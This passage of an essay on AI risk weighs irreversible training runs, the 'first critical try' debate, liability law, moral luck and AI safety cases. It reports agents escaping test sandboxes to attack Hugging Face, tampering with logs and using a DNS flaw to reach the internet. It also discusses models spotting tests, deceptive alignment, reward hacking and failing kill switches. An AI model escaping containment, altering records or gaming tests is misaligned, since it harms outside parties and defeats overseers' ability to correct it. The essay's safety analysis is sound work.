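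If the loss were only 50 points, the same information would be worth 5, and no team should give up 30 to get it. Irreversibility alone does not justify a delay either. If nobody uses the year for research, or if only the full run could reveal the loophole, the team loses 30 points by waiting and learns nothing about the loophole.

AI developers can also usually take a partial step between waiting and running at full scale, such as training a smaller model or giving a new one to a few users first. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value change when development can be partial. A partial step may provide information that waiting would not, as long as the step itself is reversible.

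Precaution can be irreversible too. The OECD mentions spending on equipment that serves only one purpose, and the usual example in the literature on natural resources is a fishing fleet. A company that builds specialised safeguards cannot get its money back if the danger turns out to be imaginary. Delay can also lead to deaths, for example if a system that would have helped doctors stays switched off. In such cases a team has to weigh one irreversible loss against another, and can't simply choose whichever option feels more cautious.

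Competition reduces the value of waiting. Suppose the loss is 5,000 and falls on everyone, whoever causes it. Running now is worth −410, while waiting a year for a definite answer, at no cost, is worth 90. But if a rival runs the same untested design in the meantime, the team gains nothing and faces an expected loss of 500. If the chance that the rival runs is r, waiting is worth

90(1 − r) − 500r.

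At r = 0.5 this comes to −205, which is still better than running now. Once r exceeds about 0.85, the team does better by running first. Two teams that each expect the other to run may therefore both run, even though each would do better by waiting if it could rely on the other to wait too. An enforceable agreement to wait would help them more than another test.

### Reversibility as a forecast

The calculations above assume that the team knows whether it can recover from a failure, but the team has to predict this and may be wrong. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) gives the example of Viking 1, a NASA probe that landed on Mars in the 1970s. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.) Nobody could travel to Mars to fix the probe, so its engineers designed it to accept software updates by radio. In November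 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery and accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The probe could no longer receive updates, including one to correct the mistake. The engineers tried to work out where the antenna might be pointing, but they never regained contact.

Viking's engineers could correct an error only if it left the radio link working. In the same way, a team can repeat a contained AI test only while the containment holds, and OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026 from an environment that staff had repaired days before. To include this in the worked example, suppose that a failure costs 50 points if it stays contained and 5,000 if it escapes. If h is the chance that a failure escapes, the expected loss from a failure is

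50(1 − h) + 5,000h.

Running untested is then worth 85 − 495h and testing first is worth 69 − 99h, so testing first is better once h exceeds about 4 percent. By the rule of three, the team would need about 75 earlier failures, all of them contained, to be 95 percent confident that h was below that level. This also assumes that the next system is no better at escaping than the earlier ones.

The relevant probability is that of an escape given that something has already gone wrong. This may be much higher than in an ordinary run, because a system that is good at finding gaps in its scoring may also be good at finding gaps in its sandbox. A team that estimates the probability of each failure separately and multiplies them as if they were independent could badly underestimate the risk of both happening.

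Reversibility is also a matter of degree, since a second attempt can start from a worse position than the first. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post observed that the founders of a failed start-up can try again, but may have lost their capital and their reputation with investors. Similarly, an AI developer can withdraw a model after an accident but can't recall what it has leaked.

### The argument that there is only one attempt

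Yudkowsky uses Viking to support a larger claim, which is that humanity will get only one attempt at building superintelligence safely. He had set out the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay that MIRI also publishes. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can do.) It concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers intend. The main premises are:

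1. AI systems will become much more capable than people, and a sufficiently capable system could kill everyone.
2. If a system reaches that level without being aligned, it will kill everyone, so nobody will be left to correct the mistake. Yudkowsky calls operating at this level for the first time the "first critical try".
3. Developers can therefore test their methods only on weaker systems, whose failures people survive.
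4. Dangerous systems will differ from the weaker ones in ways that break methods which had worked until then.
5. Developers can't avoid the problem by stopping or by building only weak systems, because someone else will eventually build a dangerous one.

He concludes that present methods will almost certainly fail the first time it matters. He thinks people could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries, and that most of the danger comes from having neither.

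The fifth premise is about the downside of delay. In 2022 Yudkowsky expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. An agreement among powerful developers would only postpone the deadline unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere. In the terms of the worked example, r approaches 1 as the delay grows. Delay could still be valuable if researchers learned something important in the extra time.

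Yudkowsky gives three reasons for the fourth premise. A more capable system has options that weaker ones lack, such as escaping permanently or replacing its operators, and it faces a real choice about taking them only once it could succeed. Capabilities may also grow so quickly that many safeguards fail at the same time. And some problems may not appear in weak systems at all, such as a system deliberately behaving well to deceive its developers. If this deception is about average in how early it appears, around half of all the problems with superintelligence will first appear after the deception has begun, when developers can no longer trust what they see.

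Developers could try to produce the later problems early, in the laboratory. Yudkowsky replies that they would have to foresee every dangerous problem, recreate it in the right form, and find a solution that still works on the real system. If there were ten such problems, and developers had an independent 90 percent chance of succeeding with each, they would succeed with all ten only 35 percent of the time. With a 99 percent chance for each, the figure would be 90 percent. The argument therefore depends heavily on the number of separate problems and on how well laboratory solutions carry over, and Yudkowsky measures neither.

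The gap between foreseeing a kind of loophole and foreseeing the particular one also exists in alignment, where the stakes are much higher. Good behaviour in training is a proxy for alignment. A designer may fully expect that some systems could behave well in training without being aligned, and still be unable to say how the first dangerous one would do so.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the case to a general audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Kraus (2025) reviewed the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and, as the title indicates, did not think it had settled the matter.

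### Christiano's reply

The most detailed early answer came from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that powerful AI systems had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, that this might happen abruptly, and that developers would have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he rejected the claim that people can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before that try, and he said Yudkowsky often conflated it with the claim that the first critical try has to succeed.

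He pointed out that researchers already had small-scale models of alignment failures to study, and standards to aim for in understanding the inner workings of AI systems. He also denied that developers would have to make one big leap from safe systems to dangerous ones. They train systems continuously as capabilities grow, so each system should resemble the one before it. He expected AI to be useful for alignment research, by proposing ideas and finding problems with them, well before it became catastrophically dangerous.

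Christiano argued that researchers can study deception in advance. His reasoning was that if they fail to solve it, they will not live to see the later problems, whereas solving it lets them trust what they observe and go on to study the rest. This is a good answer to the worry that deception will hide other problems, but it is less convincing for problems that systems are still too weak to have. Some deceptive behaviour has appeared early enough to study, since agents in the July 2026 incident tried to tamper with their own logs.

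Christiano thought people might not use these opportunities, because developers can build profitable products without solving alignment and so may not feel forced to solve it until too late. He thought this made the institutional problem vastly harder but had a smaller effect on the scientific one. On his view, the risk of disaster could therefore still be high, but the main cause would be developers ignoring what they could have learned.

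### Many battles and one war

In a review of the book, Collier argued that people will have more than one chance if AI improves continuously, even if it improves fairly fast. *Contra Collier on IABIED* quotes this argument and disputes it.

Yudkowsky's 2026 post answers this argument with a historical example. From 1929, France built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts meant to stop Germany from winning by surprise. French planners left gaps at the forested Ardennes, which they expected would take an invader at least three days and probably a week to cross, long enough for France to move troops into place. In 1940 the German army came through faster than that, and France fell. The invasion was continuous, in that battalions crossed the border one after another, but France had no time to learn from the first battalion and rebuild its defences before the next. France could have recovered from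 losing many of the individual battles, but it had no second chance at the war as a whole.

The example shows that continuous progress doesn't guarantee a second attempt. People also have to notice a failure and correct it before the next step, so the size of each step matters less than whether there is enough time between steps to make the correction. But the example doesn't show that AI developers will lack that time. France had about eleven years between starting the forts and the invasion, and Yudkowsky mentions that it ignored war games suggesting Germany could come through the Ardennes. Someone with Christiano's view could reply that France had the relevant evidence and failed to use it.

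Several commenters on the post thought the two sides weren't addressing each other's claims. One wrote that Yudkowsky had never claimed that we learn nothing from experiments, only that we don't learn enough. Others replied that "enough" is a matter of degree, and that the post gives no way to estimate how much experience with weak systems will help with strong ones.

Sam Marks, whom another commenter had accused of misrepresenting the argument, restated his view in the same discussion. At each level of AI capability, he thinks, there is some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and developers can reduce it substantially by preparing with weaker systems. This continues for a limited number of rounds, until either a catastrophe happens or people hand the problem over to AI systems that can manage it properly. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the chances of catastrophe at each level, given survival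 up to that point, the chance of surviving n levels is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

With five levels and a 10 percent risk at each, the chance of survival is 59 percent. If preparation halves every risk, this rises to 77 percent. But suppose preparation halves the risk at the first four levels and fails at the fifth, where systems are different enough to raise the risk to 50 percent. The chance of survival then falls to 41 percent, although the first four levels would have given everyone reason to believe the methods were working.

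Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasting, offered a synthesis in the same discussion. He calls an attempt critical if failure would already be unacceptable, and a first attempt to the extent that it differs from earlier ones in ways that matter. The first rocket to reach orbit is near one end of this scale, and a capsule identical to ten that have already carried astronauts safely to the space station is near the other. Kokotajlo places superintelligence fairly far towards the rocket's end.

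He also expects more than one critical attempt, because each generation of AI systems will help to build the next. He guesses that a single attempt would have about a two-thirds chance of success if everything else went well. Two independent attempts would then both succeed about 44 percent of the time (4/9). Because of commercial pressure and the poor understanding of how AI works, he raises his estimate of failure under the companies' present plans to 80 or 90 percent. He acknowledges that these numbers are rough personal judgments.

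### Whether the lessons carry over

Yudkowsky and his more careful critics therefore agree that some failure could be final and that people can learn from earlier ones. They disagree about whether those lessons will carry over to systems that could kill everyone. In the worked example, this is a dispute about the test's 80 percent detection rate, which a team can measure only on loopholes in weaker systems. If the rate rose to 95 percent for the dangerous system, testing and then running would be worth 45 points even with a loss of 5,000. If it fell to 40 percent, the same plan would be worth −230.

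Engineers in other fields also have to rely on tests that differ from actual use. Yudkowsky's example is Mars Observer, which NASA launched in 1992 at a cost of $813 million and lost three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. Most likely, fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes over eleven months in space, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics and had flown earlier probes, but no test on the ground could have reproduced eleven months of weightlessness. Yudkowsky argues that the step from weak AI to superintelligence is a far bigger change, and that researchers understand AI much less well than NASA understood valves.

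The comparison with lost probes supports caution, but lost probes are a selective sample, just as surprising loopholes are. Other missions succeeded on their first attempt after the same kind of preparation.

Unlike a valve, an AI system may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Yudkowsky compares this to deciding whether someone can be trusted with a billion dollars by lending them ten dollars. Suppose one candidate in ten is a thief, and a thief would keep the ten dollars half the time. A candidate who returns the money then has about a 5 percent chance of being a thief. But if every thief is patient enough to return it, the chance stays at 10 percent however often one repeats the test. Kokotajlo regards the ability to recognise tests as a huge difference between AI and nearly every other field of engineering, because a car or a rocket does not try to work out whether it is in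 a test.

On the other side, results from one system have sometimes predicted the behaviour of a stronger one. Deng and colleagues, for example, used runs of a small model to forecast when a larger one would start cheating. More results like this, across many generations of models, would strengthen Christiano's case that each system resembles the last. But both of those models were far too weak to be dangerous, so the study can't show what happens at the step that worries Yudkowsky.

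In an online exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky (2016) worried that nobody would be able to test their disagreement before the critical stage. Christiano might reasonably answer that better systems would not share the faults of simple ones, while Yudkowsky could respond to good behavior in simple systems by saying that the trouble starts later. They could partly remedy this by stating in advance which results in the next generation of systems would count against their views. Such predictions could test whether lessons carry over from one survivable generation to the next, but not whether they carry over to the first generation that could do irreversible harm.

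A team may not need to settle the question before deciding what to do. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a critique of the book, accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but denies that Yudkowsky's arguments make it more than 98 percent likely. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, part of an exchange with the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that such high confidence is unnecessary, because it is hard to be more than 90 percent sure that everything would go well in a race to build superintelligence, and that already leaves at least a 10 percent chance of ruin.

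The worked example supports this reply when the decision is whether to run. With a gain of 100 and a loss of 5,000, an untested run is a bad bet if the chance of failure exceeds 100/5,100, or about 2 percent. Someone who estimates the risk at 10 percent should therefore reject it, as should someone who estimates 98 percent. They may still disagree about what to do instead. If the risk is 10 percent, better tests might bring it below 2 percent. If it is 98 percent, tests are unlikely to do that, and preventing the run is a better use of the effort. MacAskill objects that the book comes closer than he does to relying on a single approach, and he prefers to pursue many at once.

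Kokotajlo suggests two ways to make a critical attempt less dangerous. Developers can make it less of a first attempt by testing in conditions that closely match the real ones, while preventing the system from recognising the test. They can also make it less critical by adding layers of monitoring and backup, so that people survive a failure and can correct it. The second approach works even if lessons from weaker systems don't carry over perfectly, but the backup must survive the failure it is meant to correct, and Viking's radio link did not.

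## What counts as reasonable care

Courts have long dealt with people who could expect some accident but not the one that happened. Under the law of negligence, someone who fails to take reasonable care must pay for the harm that follows. Judges have had to decide how much care is reasonable and how closely the harm must match what the person could have foreseen.

### The barge and the manhole

The best-known formula for reasonable care comes from an American case of 1947, United States v. Carroll Towing. A barge broke loose in New York Harbor, drifted against a tanker whose propeller holed it, and sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Had he been aboard, he could have called for help in time. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner should take a precaution if

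B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss. Few precautions remove a danger entirely, so P is best read as the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability.

When the formula is applied to loopholes, the result depends on whether P is the probability of loss from one particular loophole or from any of them. Suppose a design has 50 possible loopholes, each with an independent 0.2 percent chance of causing a loss of 1,000 points. Closing one loophole imposes a burden of 5 points and reduces the expected loss by 2, so the formula does not require the designers to close any. But suppose they can block all 50, at a burden of 20 points, by cutting the system off from the network. The chance that at least one loophole would cause the loss is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or about 9.5 percent. The expected loss is then about 95 points, so the formula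 requires the measure. Designers who can't identify the specific loophole therefore still have a duty to take a precaution that works without identifying it.

The formula has two weaknesses here. A court estimates P after the accident, so it is prone to the same hindsight bias as the mock jurors in Duluth. Courts in negligence cases also mostly judge how carefully people carried out an activity, and seldom whether they should have started it. In the earlier worked example, a team facing a loss of 5,000 points could meet the standard of care by running its test first, although it would have done better not to run the experiment at all.

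The leading British case on foreseeing the kind of harm is Hughes v Lord Advocate (1963). Post Office workers in Edinburgh took a tea break and left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, went exploring with one of the lamps. The lamp fell into the hole, the paraffin vaporised and exploded, and the younger boy fell in and suffered severe burns. The Scottish courts rejected his claim because nobody could have foreseen the explosion. The House of Lords allowed the claim because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could reach them, and the workers did not need to foresee how the burns would happen.

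Doughty v Turner, decided soon afterwards, went the other way. A factory worker knocked a cover into a bath of molten liquid. A minute or two later, the heat changed the cover chemically, and the liquid erupted and burned a man standing nearby. A splash was foreseeable, but not an eruption. The Court of Appeal rejected the injured man's claim, though a court could have described the foreseeable kind of harm simply as burns from hot liquid.

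Much therefore depends on how broadly a court describes the kind of harm. When OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, 2026, it could have foreseen another escape through Artifactory, but not an attack on Hugging Face. A court could sensibly choose between these descriptions by looking at the precaution. Disconnecting Artifactory would have closed that route whatever the agents' target, so the broad description is the relevant one for judging what OpenAI should have done.

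### Paying without fault

Under strict liability, a victim can claim compensation without proving carelessness. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of rubble from a neighbour's blasting and a bite from a neighbour's pet tiger. The neighbour is liable even after taking reasonable precautions. American law applies this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and can create large risks for others even when people are careful. Weil would treat frontier AI development in much the same way.

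Under such a rule, a victim would still have to show that the AI system caused the harm, but not which loophole its developer should have foreseen. A developer that must pay whether or not it could have foreseen the loophole has a reason to use everything it knows about its system to choose precautions, including ones that no court would have thought of. It also has a reason to ask whether the run is worth doing.

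This works only if the developer can pay and somebody is left to receive the money. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. He therefore proposes punitive damages, which are payments beyond the harm done, in smaller cases that do reach court. Suppose a way of training creates a 1 in 10 chance of an incident that does $10 million of damage, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe valued at $10 trillion. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $100 million. To make the developer bear it in advance, a court would have to add

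$100 million / 0.1 = $1 billion

to the compensation for each small incident.

That is 100 times the damage actually done. The US Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will seldom be constitutional. Weil's own summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, lists the limits on punitive damages and the need to prove negligence as the two main shortcomings of current law. It describes his remedies as much more controversial than his account of the problem. A court would also have to estimate the probability of the catastrophe, and the physicists who reviewed colliders and bombs had no agreed way to do that.

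Another objection is that developers might get rid of only the small incidents that trigger damages. This would save them money and leave the risk of catastrophe unchanged, while everyone else would lose the warnings. The reply in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* concedes the point and proposes that the damages formula give heavy weight to how closely the risk of a small incident correlates with the risk of catastrophe. Damages would be highest for incidents that a developer can prevent only by making its systems safer in general. The proposal in effect uses small incidents as a proxy for catastrophe, and as with any proxy, developers could improve the measure without reducing the risk it stands for.

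The AI policy writers van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung see tort law as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives. Weil disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), because he thinks liability addresses the core problem directly. According to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), by early 2026 his framework also included compulsory insurance that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities. Insurance helps when a company would otherwise go bankrupt before paying its victims, but not when the loss is larger than any insurer could cover.

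Mowshowitz draws a similar line in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. He would accept some expected damage from training if it stayed well within OpenAI's ability to pay and OpenAI did pay, but he regards unbounded damage as very different. The usual legal remedy for unbounded damage is an order to stop. In September 2026 Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until it had guardrails approved by third parties. Mowshowitz was unsure whether the case had merit.

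### European rules and the test that escapes

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, once they apply, require providers to identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The Act does not define "reasonably foreseeable", but nothing in the wording suggests that a risk is foreseeable only if the provider can name the particular loophole. A provider that has read about reward hacking could hardly call that kind of loophole unforeseeable.

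However, most of what happens before release falls outside the Act. Article 2(8), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes research, testing and development on AI systems or models before they are placed on the market or put into service. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* summarises the rule the same way. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, argues that the Act applies once a company deploys a system internally, but agrees that training and experiments before deployment are exempt. A separate exemption covers systems built and used solely for scientific research.

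The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as testing outside a laboratory or simulated environment to gather data about a system's intended use. That definition does not obviously include an evaluation that reached real companies by accident, although its designers believed they had sealed it off. The exclusion also covers only systems not yet on the market, so a developer probably could not rely on it when testing a model it already sells.

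The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers software and does not require claimants to prove negligence. Under the directive, they must show that a product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused the damage. Member states must bring the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

A manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defence. The test is objective, so failing to look is no excuse. The defence may also be narrower for AI than it first appears. Nobody at the University of Freiburg knew of the Q*bert bug until an ordinary training run exposed it. One could argue that any loophole an available search program would have found was discoverable, even if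 no designer could have thought of it. If so, the defence narrows as automated search improves. The Directive is too new for courts to have settled the question.

The Directive has no general exemption for research. Latham & Watkins' *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024) explains that "manufacturer" includes anyone who develops a product solely for their own use, and that AI providers count as manufacturers. But a manufacturer is liable only once it has placed the product on the market or put it into service, which means first using it in a commercial activity. A model that staff rely on for daily work may meet that condition, but one still in training probably does not. The Directive also compensates only people, not companies, and excludes damage to data used for professional purposes, so Hugging Face could not have claimed under it for July's intrusion.

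### Luck and the failure to find out

Whether designers deserve blame is a separate question from what the law requires. In the 1970s, Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams raised the central difficulty, which they called moral luck. In one of Nagel's examples, a lorry driver has neglected to have his brakes checked, and a child runs into the road. If the brakes fail and the child dies, the driver will blame himself terribly. If no child had appeared, he would have been guilty of the same neglect but would hardly have thought about it. People ordinarily believe that nobody deserves blame for what they can't control, yet they blame the driver far more when the child dies.

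An evaluator who leaves a test environment connected to the internet, as Anthropic did, is in the same position as the driver. Another company could make the same mistake and avoid an incident only because its models happened not to use the connection.

Williams used the term "agent-regret" for what a driver feels after killing a child through no fault of his own. A bystander wouldn't feel it, and people would think less of the driver if he felt nothing. This suggests a way to reconcile the two reactions. The quality of a decision depends on what its makers knew, but people who cause damage owe more afterwards than bystanders do, such as prompt notice, an explanation and help with repairs. Strict liability draws the same distinction, since it makes people pay for damage without implying that they did anything wrong.

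Ignorance is not always an excuse either. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith describes a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He didn't know the danger, but he would have known if he had read the latest issue of his medical journal. Smith calls his failure to read it a "benighting act", because it leaves him ignorant of the danger when he later treats the baby. She asks whether he is to blame for the injury or only for not reading the journal. In her account, the later act is linked to the earlier one because it falls within the earlier act's known risk. A doctor who stops reading journals knows that he may give an outdated treatment, even if he cannot say which.

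Designers often know that skipping a check lets certain kinds of failure through, as when a team doesn't ask its physicists about the coils or never tries to reach a public address from inside its sandbox. Such a team can be at fault for a particular failure that it did not foresee. But if no reasonable inquiry would have uncovered the loophole, the missing inquiry did not cause the team's ignorance, and under Smith's test the team is at fault only for a careless habit.

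Other philosophers have pointed out a regress. If the doctor didn't realise he was falling behind on his reading, that ignorance is culpable only if it came from an earlier fault, and so on. The regress stops when someone knowingly decides not to find out. There is some evidence that this happened at OpenAI. According to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report carried by DT Next, two employees emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face intrusion to warn that staff were not properly monitoring new models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes such concerns seriously.

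If this account is accurate, it weakens the defence that nobody at OpenAI saw the events of May to July as one sequence. The executives had heard that the company might fail to notice misbehaviour in its tests, and they chose speed. The slow detection in July was well within the risk they had accepted, even though they could not have known from the emails that agents would attack Hugging Face.

### Who is to blame for a vague instruction

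Designers could also blame the system. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave language models access to a computer and the task of beating a strong chess engine. Some tried to win by altering the files that recorded the position. Palisade presented this as a reason to doubt that such models are trustworthy. A critic replied online that the instructions were at fault.

The critic imagined a client who waves at an area full of branches and tells some landscapers to clear up the mess. If they also demolish a spotless white gazebo there, the client has learned something worrying about the landscapers, but if they throw out an unlabelled sculpture made of branches, he has learned only that he gives bad instructions. An experimenter who gives sufficiently poor instructions can produce any number of failures like the sculpture without learning anything about the system.

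An opponent answered that reward hacking has never implied malice, and that nobody thinks the boat in CoastRunners meant to harm its designers. Experiments like Palisade's are useful because they show how bad an instruction has to be before a system goes wrong. His impression was that the instruction has to be fairly careless, and that trouble isn't hard to avoid on most low-stakes tasks. He cared more about whether a model works against its user's interests when it clearly knows the user would object.

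That last question separates many of the recorded cases. The boat had no way to learn that it was supposed to finish a race, so the fault lay entirely with the scoring. The agents that joined the July attack recognised that it was outside their task, so they resemble the landscapers who knocked down the gazebo.

Faulting the agents does not excuse OpenAI, which wrote the task, trained the models and had sometimes rewarded them for similar workarounds. The division of blame matters more when one company builds a model and another uses it. A customer who gives a sloppy instruction bears some of the responsibility, but such instructions are common enough that a developer releasing a model can foresee them.

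### A case before the run

Unlike damages and blame, a safety case is meant to come before any harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries with dangerous equipment have long used them, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them for AI development, including training, as well as for deployment. Safety cases also shift the burden of proof to the designers, who have to show that the run is safe enough, whereas in a negligence case the claimant has to show that the designers were careless.

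OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* notes that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not a model's later deployment.

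The journalist Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives a detailed account in Chinese of what a case must contain. It has to cover three technical areas:

- **Alignment training.** Developers review the training data, adjust the graders, and use agents to find and repair environments that reward cheating. They also track whether models recognise tests and behave differently in them.
- **Containment.** Several layers of security surround the sandbox and the infrastructure that hosts it, teams keep attacking both to find gaps, and nobody can alter the records of what agents did.
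- **Monitoring.** Live monitors must catch a high share of the known kinds of misbehaviour. If staff do not acknowledge a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

Another member of the team then writes a dissent, looking for weaknesses in the case and estimating the risk independently, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors must have enough access to verify it. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case, the company must start a plan to pause every affected run.

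Everyone with a veto works for the company whose release schedule a veto would delay, and the emails about monitoring show why that matters. Outside checks have begun, but they are limited. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on November 16. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at the company for four months to assess, among other things, whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

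### Loopholes missing from the case

The requirement that monitors catch *known* kinds of misbehaviour has a weakness, because a case for safety can correctly answer every danger on a list and still miss the loophole that the system uses. Mowshowitz says he still worries about this "enumeration pattern", although he thinks OpenAI would be far better off if it did everything on its list.

We can test the guidelines on the July 7 decision to resume the cyber evaluations if we suppose that they covered evaluations too. A dissent written that day could not have named the flaw that agents exploited on July 13. But under the guidelines, developers should attack every service a model could reach, which would have included Artifactory. The dissent could also have cited the earlier escapes as grounds to expect another, though this might not have persuaded any of the leaders to use a veto.

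A harder test came on September 20, after OpenAI had disconnected Artifactory, when a model in training used a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. An argument that the model had no way out would have been false, even though its authors had closed every route they knew of. The remaining layers of protection mattered more, because somebody noticed the problem and stopped the run.

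OpenAI has since moved toward safeguards that do not depend on a list. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that frontier training should have no live internet access, and that teams of the company's strongest models continuously try to break out of the training system. OpenAI has also built a control that can stop the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order. In that time, 1,200 agents each issuing a command every five seconds could still carry out 8,400 commands. The control may also fail. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that David Robinson, who had worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, cited a recent incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. He argues that AI companies work with far less redundancy than the nuclear and aviation industries.

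For an irreversible run, a safety case would therefore have to address what happens if the case itself is wrong, which OpenAI's published headings only touch on. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that a mathematical guarantee is probably infeasible, but that a safety case should ideally support a bound on the probability of catastrophe. As the physicists' safety reports showed, such a bound means little unless it includes the chance that the argument is flawed.

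On November 30, OpenAI's Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, also called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would depend on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Monitoring is useful for loopholes that designers did not list, because people who can follow a model's behaviour have some chance of noticing a trick that nobody predicted.

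OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity is another proxy, since two models could predict text equally well but differ greatly in how readily they cheat. The company also cites the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in September as a reason for common standards. A developer that stops alone may fall behind without making the world safer, but that doesn't make its own run less dangerous. Reasonable care requires it not to start unless it can show that people would survive a failure it hasn't thought of and be able to correct it.
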